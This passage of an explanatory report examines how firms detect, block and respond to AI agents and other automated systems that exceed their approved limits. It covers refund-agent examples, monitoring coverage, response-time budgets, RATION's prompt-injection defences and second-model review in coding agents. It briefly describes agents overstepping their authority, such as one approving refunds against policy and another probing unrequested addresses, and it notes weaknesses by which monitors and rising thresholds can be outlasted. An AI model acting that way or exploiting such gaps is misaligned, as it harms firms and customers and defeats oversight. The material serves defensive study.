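# Detecting when automated decision systems exceed their approved limits before harm accumulates

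## What counts as an automated system leaving its approved limits?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Trading firms use such systems to place orders, banks use them to stop suspicious card payments, and insurers use them to settle small claims. More recently, firms have added AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that can run code, send messages or move money. The model reads a request and chooses which tool to use. Someone with authority normally sets limits on what a system may do, in a single action or in total. These are its approved limits, and an action, running total or pattern of decisions that falls outside any of them is a breach.

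People break limits too, but software differs mostly in its throughput, the number of decisions or actions it completes per unit of time. A clerk who misreads a policy will mishandle a few cases before a colleague notices, while software with the same error repeats it on every case until someone stops it. At trading speeds, that can ruin a firm. In 2012, faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

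Refunds make a convenient example, because the limits are easy to state and the harm is money. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent answer refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides, and calls a payment tool that sends the money. It settles 300 requests a day. The head of customer service has approved four limits:

1. No single refund above $200.
2. No more than $10,000 in refunds a day.
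3. Fewer than 1% of decisions wrong, judged by the shop's written refund policy.
4. No combination of permitted actions that sends money or customer data where it should not go. The agent may update a customer's bank details, and it may issue a refund, but it may not do one after the other so that a stranger collects the money.

Most limits on automated systems apply to a single action, a running total, the pattern of many decisions, or the result of a sequence of permitted actions.

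Breaches and mistakes are different. A $250 refund breaches the $200 limit even if the customer deserved all of it. A $150 refund to a customer who deserved nothing is a mistake within that limit, and such mistakes breach the 1% limit only if there are enough of them. These small mistakes are hard to notice because no single one looks alarming. For example, Digital Today reports an account by IBM's Suja Viswesan of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

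### What a monitor has to observe

A monitor can check the $200 limit using only the request itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells this sort of check and opened it to all customers in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool as its worked example. A gateway intercepts every call the agent makes to the tool. A one-line rule permits refunds under $1,000, so the gateway allows a request for $500 and refuses one for $2,000. It also refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. The rule is outside the agent's code, so it applies in the same way however the developers built the agent.

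Someone still has to write the rule correctly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* (Cedar is the language for these rules) gives a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", then a rule that permits only amounts below 500. The gateway therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, even though it meets the stated limit. The error is small, but it shows that the limit a manager approved can differ from the limit in the code, and the gateway can check refunds only against the latter.

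Fifty refunds of $200 use up the shop's $10,000 daily limit, but a fifty-first would still pass the single-refund rule. According to AWS, each rule's outcome depends only on who is making the request, which action and gateway are involved, and the data attached to that request. Such a rule can't enforce a daily limit unless another component keeps a running total of refunds and supplies it with each request.

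In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that keeps running totals. It intercepts each call an agent proposes, checks it against any limit on single actions, then checks whether it would push an accumulated quantity over its limit. The monitor updates the totals after a permitted call has run. They argue that tracking totals is necessary because harm can build up while every action stays within the rules. For example, a malicious instruction hidden in a log file could lead an agent to restart a service so often that it never comes back up, even though the agent has permission for each restart.

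A total also needs an owner. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives each agent and each session its own budget for tool calls, spending and changes per time window. A shop that runs ten copies of its refund agent under such a scheme, each with a budget of $10,000, has in effect approved $100,000 a day, unless it also counts across all ten. And the pressure on a total need not come from any fault in the shop's software. Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, warns that customers now send AI agents of their own to pursue refunds, thousands at a time. Every claim may be legitimate, and the volume is the problem. (This is an opinion piece, with anecdotes from social media for evidence, but the mechanism is plausible enough.)

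The 1% error limit is harder to check because the payment record does not show whether a refund was right. Somebody has to compare the decision with the refund policy and the facts of the order, or wait for a complaint or an audit. At 300 requests a day, the limit allows fewer than three errors, so a single wrong refund does not show that the system has exceeded it. Checking the limit requires judging each of many decisions made over a defined period.

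As a substitute, firms can look for behavior that differs from past behavior. Du and colleagues do this with three quantities: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. For each type of task, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs. About one harmless run in twenty exceeds such a threshold, so some alerts will be false alarms. For that reason, their monitor blocks a call that violates an explicit limit, but only holds the call when a run looks unusual. It then prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half to avoid interrupting again at the same level. This method can also miss wrong decisions, since an agent that approves undeserved refunds in few steps would look normal on all three measures.

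To check where a sequence of actions leads, a monitor needs a record of their order and what passed from one to the next. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a test with a database query tool and a project-management tool. The policy allowed each tool alone but denied their use in that order, because database records would have flowed to an external service. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives a medical example in which a model looks up a patient list and then a medication database, both with permission, and combines them into information that nobody cleared it to have. The study's checks judged each call in isolation, and it acknowledges that they do not measure such combinations. In the shop, the change of bank details and the refund might pass through two systems with separate logs, and a monitor attached to only one of them would miss the sequence.

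Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor receives. Even a model's developer can have poor coverage of the agents that run on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined close to a million tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It could not reconstruct the longer sequences those calls belonged to, because it had no reliable way to link separate requests to one session. It could follow work from start to finish in its own coding product, where it controls the whole system. Customers can have poor coverage too, because common agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records a firm needs for monitoring, as the nonprofit Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*.

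The amount of coverage needed depends on the limit. If the shop reviews a random tenth of its refunds, it can still estimate an error rate, given time, but it would miss about nine in ten refunds above $200. When the harm comes from a change of bank details followed by a refund, the sample would miss the refund just as often and would never include the change of bank details, because it contains only refunds.

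### Before the action or after it

A blocking check runs after the system proposes an action and before the action takes effect. After-the-fact monitoring reviews actions that have already taken effect, whether seconds or weeks later. The same rule can be used for both. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting where the gateway evaluates a rule on live traffic and records the result but blocks nothing. With the $200 rule in that mode, the gateway logs a $2,000 refund but lets it through, whereas it would block the refund if the rule were active.

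Firms have good reason to start with the log, which counts the requests whose outcome a new rule would have changed. This lets a firm find out how much legitimate business the rule would stop before it stops any. That matters most for rules based on a score, such as a model's estimate of how likely a message is to be malicious. A threshold that is too low blocks legitimate requests, as AWS points out, and one that is too high may let threats through.

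A real-time monitor can still act too late, as when a dashboard turns red one second after a payment. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats real-time monitoring and later auditing as separate practices, which is a useful way to divide the work. For the customer's bank balance, though, it matters more whether the check came before the transfer. Some breaches can only be detected afterward. For example, if a system has a maximum error rate, no check can block the refund that pushes it over the limit when nobody yet knows that the refund was an error.

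Escalation is an option between blocking and allowing an action. It passes a flagged case to a person or team who can judge it or stop the system. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway suspends a call that needs approval and shows a human the requester's identity, the stated reason, the exact details and a preview of what would change. The approval covers that one call and then expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. The shop could hold a $350 refund until a supervisor has looked at the order.

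Whether checking afterwards is good enough depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent grants store credit by mistake, the shop can cancel it the next morning, provided the customer hasn't spent it. A bank transfer to a stranger usually can't be recovered. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. These figures are mildly reassuring about agents in general but are weak evidence about refund agents, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is often easy to reverse. The estimates also rely on Claude's classification of the calls from partial context.

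### Why agents need detection while they run

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by Partnership on AI in September 2025 with authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub and several universities and policy institutes, makes the fullest case for monitoring agents as they act. Its argument starts from how agents differ from earlier generative AI. If a chatbot gives bad advice about refunds, a person still has to act on it and may notice the error, but an agent that makes the same error issues the refund itself. Because the agent's own actions directly cause the incident, someone has to catch the error while the agent is running. When an agent works through many steps, an early error can also affect everything that follows.

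Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behavior as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then halts the agent or escalates to a human. Whether an agent needs it depends on the stakes, whether its actions can be reversed, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do, such as keep a memory between sessions or choose and chain its own tools. The first two factors increase the refund agent's need for detection, because it handles personal and financial data, which Partnership on AI lists under high stakes, and initiates financial transactions, which it lists under irreversible actions. The agent's affordances are modest if it follows a fixed workflow with two or three tools, and greater if the shop lets it pick tools freely. Partnership on AI wants checks before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single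 control will catch every failure.

The case for such detection rests on how agents work and on experience in other safety-critical industries, not on measurements of how much harm it prevents. The organization acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either sends people too many alerts or misses the failures that matter.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) accepts that restricting what an agent can do matters, but argues that relying on restrictions alone assumes you can predict the failures. (Madhulika Srikumar also worked on the 2025 report.) That seems right. Where the shop can write down a limit and test it in advance, as with $200 per refund, it should simply block anything over the limit. Monitoring is worthwhile for failures nobody thought of, such as the bank-details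 trick. The article concedes that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale does not yet exist, while the share of agent tools that take direct action, such as editing files or executing transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Detect, decide, stop, repair

An alert prevents harm only if it leads to action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effect. For a breach of approved limits, it helps to divide this loop into four steps: detect, decide, stop and repair. Stopping the system and repairing its effects are separate steps because they can take very different amounts of time and may fall to different people.

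Suppose the refund total passes the $10,000 limit at two in the afternoon. To detect the breach, the shop needs an up-to-date running total and an alert that reaches someone. That person then has to find out what caused the alert before deciding how to respond. The log may have counted some refunds twice, in which case it is a false alarm. A faulty batch of kettles may have gone out, in which case the breach is real but every refund is proper, and the sensible response may be to raise the limit for the day, if the person has the authority. Or the agent may have begun to accept forged receipts.

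To stop the agent, somebody has to cut off its access to the payment tool and deal with any payments already in the queue, which would otherwise still go out. According to Gaube and colleagues, that person needs permission, skill, a correct understanding of the situation, and an intervention that is available at that moment. An employee on the night shift who can read the alert but cannot disable the tool is responsible for the agent without being able to stop it. The agent's exposure is the harm it can do before it has stopped, which grows with its throughput and with every minute that the first three steps take.

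Repair means trying to recover the wrong refunds, correcting the shop's accounts, and changing whatever let the forged receipts through. Some of this work falls to people who never saw the alert. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people act on individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study aggregate data over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. Real-time overseers can pass problems they can't fix to the systemic team. The supervisor can cancel a store credit immediately, but the developers have to supply a new test for forged receipts. Until they do, the shop must either keep the agent off or check its receipts by hand.

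## How fast must a breach be detected?

How quickly a firm must act depends on how fast the breach does harm. For a system that makes many similar decisions, a rough estimate of the exposure is:

Exposure = throughput × share of decisions that are wrong × harm per wrong decision × (detection delay + time to decide + time to stop)

The response time is the time to decide plus the time to stop. The harm figure should exclude whatever the firm can recover later, so a retailer that gets back half the money from its wrong refunds can halve the figure.

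Suppose a larger retailer than the shop above runs a refund agent with no cap on the daily total. After a faulty update, one decision in five is wrong, at an average cost of $40. The alert comes after 30 minutes, someone takes another 15 to decide what to do, and stopping the agent takes five. At 200 decisions an hour, 40 of them wrong, the retailer loses $1,600 an hour, or about $1,300 before the agent stops. A payment platform with the same error rate, average cost and delays, but 100 decisions a second, would lose $2.4 million.

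The same formula, turned round, gives the longest delay a firm can tolerate:

Longest tolerable delay = acceptable loss ÷ (throughput × share of decisions that are wrong × harm per wrong decision)

If each firm is willing to lose $10,000 to a breach, the retailer has 6.25 hours to detect it and the platform has 12.5 seconds. The table also includes the small shop, which gets 300 requests a day.

| Throughput | Rate of loss | Loss in 50 minutes | Time until the loss reaches $10,000 |
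|---|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | $2,400 a day | $83 | about 4 days |
| 200 an hour | $1,600 an hour | $1,333 | 6.25 hours |
| 100 a second | $800 a second | $2.4 million | 12.5 seconds |

All three firms have the same budget of 1,250 decisions, 250 of them wrong. Throughput only determines how soon the system makes them. A statistical monitor that needs 2,000 decisions to detect the change would therefore be too late for any of these firms. Slowing the system down would give people more time, but it wouldn't give the monitor any more decisions to work with.

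The budget also has to cover everything that happens after the alert, including any time a flagged case spends in a reviewer's queue. Even if the platform's monitor raised the alarm instantly, the 20-minute response would still cost $960,000. A better detector is nearly useless to the platform until the platform can stop the system without waiting for someone to decide. The retailer could keep its 20-minute response and still have almost six hours for detection.

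Nobody knows the error rate of a future breach, so a firm has to choose which rate to plan for. If every decision were wrong, the budget would shrink to 250 decisions, which the retailer makes in 75 minutes and the platform in 2.5 seconds. A breach with a lower error rate allows more time but is harder to notice.

### Time limits in cars and chemical plants

Safety engineers work out similar time budgets for physical machines. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses a fault tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval, so the detection time plus the reaction time must be less than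 the interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

*Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2020) works through a case where automatic steering fails on a bend at 100 km/h. The tires return to the straight-ahead position, the car begins to leave its path after 0.14 seconds, and it touches the lane marking 0.85 seconds later, for a total of 0.99 seconds. The car needs about half a second to settle once it has steering again, which leaves 0.49 seconds for the backup to take over. On a much tighter bend, only 0.24 seconds remain, even at 50 km/h. The engineers therefore kept a second controller running the same calculations all the time, and it can take over within 10 milliseconds.

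Kaihara and colleagues used the road and the car to calculate the interval, then designed a backup to fit it. A firm could likewise start from the rate of loss before it looks at what monitoring products can do. Payments still queued when someone switches the refund agent off are the equivalent of the half-second of settling time.

The corresponding term in IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, is process safety time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives its definition as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does nothing. According to the standard, this time depends only on the process, so a faster sensor doesn't lengthen it. The safety function must also finish early enough to allow for lag, such as the time a vessel takes to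 cool. The chip manufacturer Texas Instruments (2023) describes the automotive term, fault tolerant time interval, as similar to process safety time in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard.

Engineers also set alarms early enough to allow time for a response. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reproduces the application guidance for IEC 61511, gives the example of a system that must close a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. It advises setting the trigger below the hazardous value, with an allowance for response time and measurement error. The small shop could do the same with its $10,000 daily limit. If refunds are going out at $3,000 an hour and the shop needs 20 minutes to decide and stop, it will pay out another $1,000 after the alert, so the alert should come at $9,000.

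These estimates should assume the worst case. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, an engineer's guide to the safety standards, explains that designers add up the worst-case time for each step and use measurements only to check that the total is plausible. For example, a test that runs once an hour can take a full hour to find a fault, although the average is half that. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an engineering users' association, likewise says that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. For the retailer, the worst case is presumably an alert on a holiday night, when the only person who can disable the payment tool is asleep.

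A common rule of thumb in the process industries is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary. The spare half allows for equipment that slows with age, such as a valve that starts to stick. Dearden calculates that this margin corresponds to a slowdown of about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. Equipment that hardly ages needs a much smaller margin. Dearden prefers to estimate the slowdown for each part, measure the response when the system is new and test it again in service. The rule has no firmer basis for refunds, but the advice to retest seems right, because staff and software change, and a response that took 20 minutes last year may now take an hour.

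### When the time to harm is unknown

Engineers can set a time budget for a car by counting back from the moment it leaves its lane. Wrong refunds cost money from the first one, so their time budget runs until losses reach $10,000. Someone in the firm chose that figure. A different manager might choose $50,000, which would make the time budget five times as long.

A detection deadline is harder to set when the harm falls on other people. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects a claim, a week's delay may be a nuisance to one customer but cause another to lose their home, and the insurer often can't tell which customers are at risk of serious harm. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the automotive intervals to networks of connected devices, where the aim is to react before customers lose trust. That aim is reasonable, but it is hard to say how many minutes it takes for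 a customer to stop trusting a company.

Timing is also less exact for cars than the steering example might suggest. According to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurred, but they currently use subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event began. They propose scoring the hazard from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, speed and visibility, and agreeing on a threshold score that marks the onset. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 contains instructions to identify the interval and divide it up but very little guidance on how. A firm that can only estimate its interval as one to six hours is therefore not doing so badly, provided it plans for one hour.

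The start of the interval can also be uncertain. Dearden measures from the moment a reading reaches the trigger point, because the initiating event may be impossible to date. That makes sense for a pressure vessel, which does no damage while the pressure is still climbing toward the trigger, but it would work badly for refunds. The agent may have been paying out wrongly for days before any alert, and measuring from the alert would leave out most of the loss.

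Stopping a machine usually makes it safe, although Analog Devices points out that this isn't true of an airplane in flight. Stopping a refund agent only makes customers wait. But if a bank switches off the software that screens card payments, it must either let fraud through or decline everybody's card. The calculation should then include the harm from stopping, since a false alarm would also cause it.

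### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that many small losses add up at a steady rate, so it can mislead when losses are rare and large. Suppose an agent makes 200 supplier payments an hour and sends one in a thousand to the wrong account, at $25,000 each. The average loss is $5,000 an hour, so the formula gives a firm with a $10,000 tolerance two hours to detect the problem. But most two-hour periods contain no wrong payment, and the first wrong payment exceeds the tolerance immediately. If the firm can't recover the money, it has to catch the wrong payment before it goes out, because any later detection is too late.

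In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion, arguing that people control a system only if they can intervene while the outcome can still change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, and may have no chance of working when the agents' actions are consequential and irreversible.

Harm can also speed up. If the retailer's agent accepts forged receipts, the people who discover this may tell others, and the number of bad claims might double every hour. Losses would still begin at $1,600 an hour, but the total would reach $10,000 after about 2.4 hours instead of 6.25. If the retailer still stopped the agent at 6.25 hours, it would lose about $173,000. Errors inside a single task can also compound, and *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) argues that such failures become a dominant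 source of cost as agents take on longer tasks.

A boundary may also stop the harm from growing. *CPS Engineering* (2021), on systems that combine computers with physical machinery, describes how slow detection lets errors spread until a boundary contains them. The small shop's cap on daily refunds is such a boundary. If a blocking check enforces the cap, the shop can't lose more than $10,000 in a day, however slow its monitor is. The retailer has no cap, so its exposure keeps growing with time.

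Wrong decisions also tend to cluster, because they often have a single cause. An error rate of one in five over a five-day working week could mean the same rate every day, or it could mean that every decision was wrong on Tuesday and none on the other days. On that Tuesday the retailer would lose $8,000 an hour, and its 6.25-hour budget would shrink to 75 minutes. Averages from past incidents can therefore make the budget look much longer than it is.

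A shared cause is even worse when it affects the monitor too. The vocabulary for ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) gives the example of a car that compares two temperature sensors and registers a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the car registers nothing. Guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes a similar case, in which a tank's control system and safety system share one level sensor. If the sensor reads too low, the control system lets in more liquid and the safety system does nothing. A shop could have the same problem if it uses a second copy of an AI model to check the first copy's refunds, using the same order records. The detection delay would then last until somebody noticed the breach another way. The Bureau's guidance recommends different designs and physical separation, but warns that instruments from different manufacturers may add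 little protection if they connect to the process in the same way.

### Can people govern a system that acts at machine speed?

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, argue that governance by people cannot work for AI agents, because agents act at machine speed while people have to notice a problem, evaluate it, escalate it and then act. Their evidence is two cyberattack figures from security companies. They say CrowdStrike documented AI-enabled intruders spreading through a victim's network in 27 seconds, and Mandiant recorded handoffs between attackers in 22 seconds. They call the mismatch an "architectural impossibility" because no such human process can intervene in 27 seconds. They propose software that would inspect each interaction and permit, modify, deny or escalate it within 100 milliseconds, but this is a design target and they haven't yet tested the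 system.

The argument that people respond too slowly is right for a 27-second window. But it is unclear whether its two figures describe typical attacks or the fastest on record, which makes a large difference to how often people would be too slow. The figures also describe intruders, who have good reason to hurry, whereas a company's own refund agent that has started to misread a policy isn't trying to act before someone can stop it.

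For a firm's own systems, the rate of loss matters more than the speed of a single action. The retailer's agent might decide each case in a fraction of a second, but at 200 cases an hour the firm still has 6.25 hours before losses reach its $10,000 tolerance. With the same error rate and tolerance, a detection and response process that takes 50 minutes is fast enough up to 1,500 decisions an hour. Above that, the firm has to speed up detection or response, and at 100 decisions a second no process that waits for a person is fast enough. Timely human intervention is therefore impossible only for some systems, and a firm can work out whether its own is one of them. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the more cautious claim that effective oversight is difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, especially when several agents interact, which seems closer to the truth than calling it impossible.

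Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also want enforcement to match the speed of the system it governs. This is already possible for explicit rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that its software took a few millionths of a second to check a proposed action against its rules. The checks have to run next to the agent to avoid network delay, and classifying the data in each record remains the main source of delay. Software can therefore enforce the $200 refund limit fast enough, but this speed doesn't help with undeserved refunds below that amount.

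Stopping a breach and repairing its effects take longer than confirming it, even when the whole process is automated. *AIR* (2026) tested a system that automatically identifies incidents in an agent's work, contains them and restores what the agent changed. Once a rule had triggered, confirming that an incident had occurred took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Containment and recovery typically took about as long as the agent's run, because the system has to use tools to undo the changes. The test measured time from when a rule triggered, so the results exclude any period when the agent was already misbehaving but had not yet triggered a rule.

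People can also decide in advance when a system should stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at preset price levels so that nobody has to make the decision during a panic. People can take their time choosing the levels, and the halt is still fast because it is automatic. The difficulty is foreseeing what the trigger should measure. An exchange can watch the price, but the retailer may have no such number for forged receipts.

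*Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a survey by CSA and Token Security in which organizations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. The lack of monitoring may be more worrying than the 27 seconds, because a breach by an unmonitored agent can go undetected until a customer complains or an auditor happens to look, which could take months whatever the system's throughput.

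## Which breaches can be blocked before the action takes effect?

A firm can block a breach in advance if a check can detect it from the proposed action and the records available at that moment. The small shop's $200 limit and $10,000 daily limit both meet this condition. Its limit on wrong decisions doesn't, though a second AI model can catch some individual errors before the money goes out.

Suppose the shop has already refunded $9,900 today when the agent decides to refund another $150. The agent produces a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool, the order and the amount, and the check intercepts it before it reaches the payment system. The amount is below $200, so the check then calculates what the running total would be after the refund, which is $10,050. It refuses the call and returns a message saying which limit applied. If the agent had proposed $80 instead,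 the check would have allowed the call and raised the total to $9,980 once the payment had gone through.

The RATION monitor from Du and colleagues updates the total only after the payment, which could let spending slightly exceed the limit when several copies of an agent share one total. If the total is $9,900, two $80 refunds proposed at the same moment could both pass the check and bring the total to $10,060. The shop can avoid this by reserving the money when the check approves a call and releasing it if the payment fails.

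A check can also hold a call until the agent, a second model or a person has reviewed it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* adds other options, such as changing the details of a call or narrowing what the agent may do for the rest of the session. For example, a check could cut a $250 refund to $200, though the shop may still owe the customer $50.

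### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit warns or asks for confirmation, and someone can override it. Trading firms use both to screen their orders. The shop's $200 limit would be soft if a supervisor could approve a $350 refund.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer, and its settings include both hard and soft rules. A hard rule applies whatever the user wants. A soft rule blocks an action unless the user has asked for that exact action, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a direct request to do so would. According to Anthropic, a programmer can also add exceptions that override an organization's soft rules, so a manager can't use a soft rule to set a firm limit for staff.

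Even the hard rules in this part of the settings are ordinary sentences, so a model has to recognize when one applies. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a separate list of patterns that the software applies before the model considers the action. These patterns are predictable, but they match text literally and may miss a prohibited command, since the same command can often be written in more than one way.

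### When the check itself fails

If a check crashes or takes too long, the system can either let the action proceed (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a layer of checks that sits between an AI agent and a robot and fails closed. They acknowledge that halting can itself cause failures in time-critical work.

Claude Code also fails closed. It refuses an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict, as Anthropic explains. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a review that times out doesn't count as a refusal. The software tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

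Before a task starts, RATION uses a language model to extract hard limits from the user's request. If the model's output is unusable twice in a row, the task goes ahead without those limits. Other checks still apply, but the agent's behavior may not reveal that the hard limits are missing. When money is at stake, it seems better to refuse the task until somebody supplies the limits.

### How long a rule check takes

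Rule checks take much less time than agent actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* puts the time available for each agent action at 100 milliseconds to several seconds. In a test of 20,000 checks against a 32-clause policy, the paper's software averaged 5 to 15 microseconds per check, depending on how many people and agents had passed the authority along. At least 99% of checks finished within 20 microseconds, or 0.02% of the shortest action time.

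Qin and colleagues found that each check took an average of 0.47 microseconds in a Python simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base, and 99% of checks finished within 0.72 microseconds. They estimate that messages between the parts of a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. The messages could take about a thousand times as long as the check, but even 500 microseconds is only 0.5% of a 100-millisecond action.

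Both figures come from reference implementations, not large deployments. The five-plane software modeled the agent and the systems that carry out its decisions, so its timings leave out work that a real check may have to do first. At the shop, fetching the current refund total from a shared database would probably take longer than comparing it with $10,000. Still, rule checks leave so much time to spare that speed is rarely a good reason to omit them.

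A fast check can still apply the wrong rules. In the robot simulation, the checks blocked 490 of 507 unauthorized actions and none of the 493 authorized ones. The 17 they missed were violations that depended on context, such as using a permitted skill in a setting where the policy didn't allow it. Qin and colleagues expect some false alarms in real use, where the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions is less clear.

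### How RATION derives its limits

An agent that does many kinds of work would need many limits, and writing them all by hand would be tedious, so RATION derives them for each task. Its language model first searches the user's request for limits. If the user asks for a report to go to Alice in at most two messages, the model extracts one permitted recipient and a maximum of two calls to the email tool, and both become hard limits.

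The other limits come from past runs. A model sorts earlier requests into categories by purpose, one of which covers refunds, returns and goodwill credit. For each category, RATION lists the tools that harmless runs used and refuses all others. Each category also has its own soft limits on activity, set at the 95th percentile, or at the highest value on record if there are fewer than 20 past runs. A request that fits no category gets the loosest limits, with access to every available tool and the highest thresholds of any category.

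RATION's running totals cover a single task. If an agent treated every refund request as a new task, the totals would reset to zero 300 times a day, so enforcing the $10,000 daily limit would require a counter outside RATION.

RATION also assumes the user's request is trustworthy. That is reasonable for an assistant working for its owner, but the shop's requests come from customers, who should have no say in how large a refund may be, so the shop would have to supply the hard limits itself.

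Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers had hidden malicious instructions in material the agent would read (prompt injection). RATION reduced the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% on DTap, the hardest set, and from roughly half to at most 1.4% on the other three. Agents with RATION completed about as many ordinary tasks as before (80.4% on DTap, compared with 80.7% without it). A cruder defense that restricts the agent's tools reduced successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but agents under attack then completed only 27.3% of their tasks, compared with 69.1% with RATION.

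Du and colleagues also switched on the limits one kind at a time, using DTap's telecom tasks and another set called AgentDyn.

| Limits in force | Successful attacks, telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Hard limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| Plus hard limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
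| Plus the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus soft thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The hard limits accounted for most of the prevented attacks. The soft thresholds prevented no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. Moving the thresholds from the 80th percentile to the highest recorded value changed the rate of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point.

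Attackers who knew how RATION worked and had up to 200 attempts per task to refine their approach raised the success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. A further safeguard reduced it to 1.2%.

One experiment involved no attacker, so it is closer to the problem of an agent that exceeds its authority on its own. The agent requested a web page that didn't exist. Without a defense, it then did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as probing addresses that nobody had asked it to visit. The best of the other defenses reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. The result is encouraging, but all the percentages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests a small test.

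### Does a rising threshold still limit the harm?

After RATION holds a call at a soft threshold, the agent can propose it again if it still considers the action necessary. RATION raises the threshold by half after each hold, because a fixed threshold would stall a long but legitimate task at every later step.

Each hold multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so a threshold that starts at 20 tool calls rises to 30, then 45, then 67.5. The method as Du and colleagues describe it sets no maximum, so an agent that always insists on continuing could make 1,000 calls after ten holds and 10,000 after sixteen.

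A soft threshold of this kind therefore gives the agent occasional chances to reconsider but doesn't limit the harm, and those chances become rarer as the activity grows. They can help when a hidden instruction has diverted the agent from its task. They help much less when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the same agent decides whether to continue.

RATION's hard limits never rise, so the harm stays bounded if a hard limit covers the quantity that causes it, such as the money refunded, and the soft threshold covers only a warning sign, such as the number of calls. A firm could also limit the number of holds. If the third hold stopped the run, the agent in the example could make no more than 45 calls. Du and colleagues suggest that a system with a user present could pass the case to that user, which would at least let someone other than the system decide.

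### Checks made by a second model

Some limits depend on what a person meant. If a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project, deleting old files may be what they wanted, or it may destroy a colleague's work. Coding agents used to ask the user in such cases, but people tire of approving requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model approve or reject the action.

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website, a separate reviewing agent approves or refuses the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found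 a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

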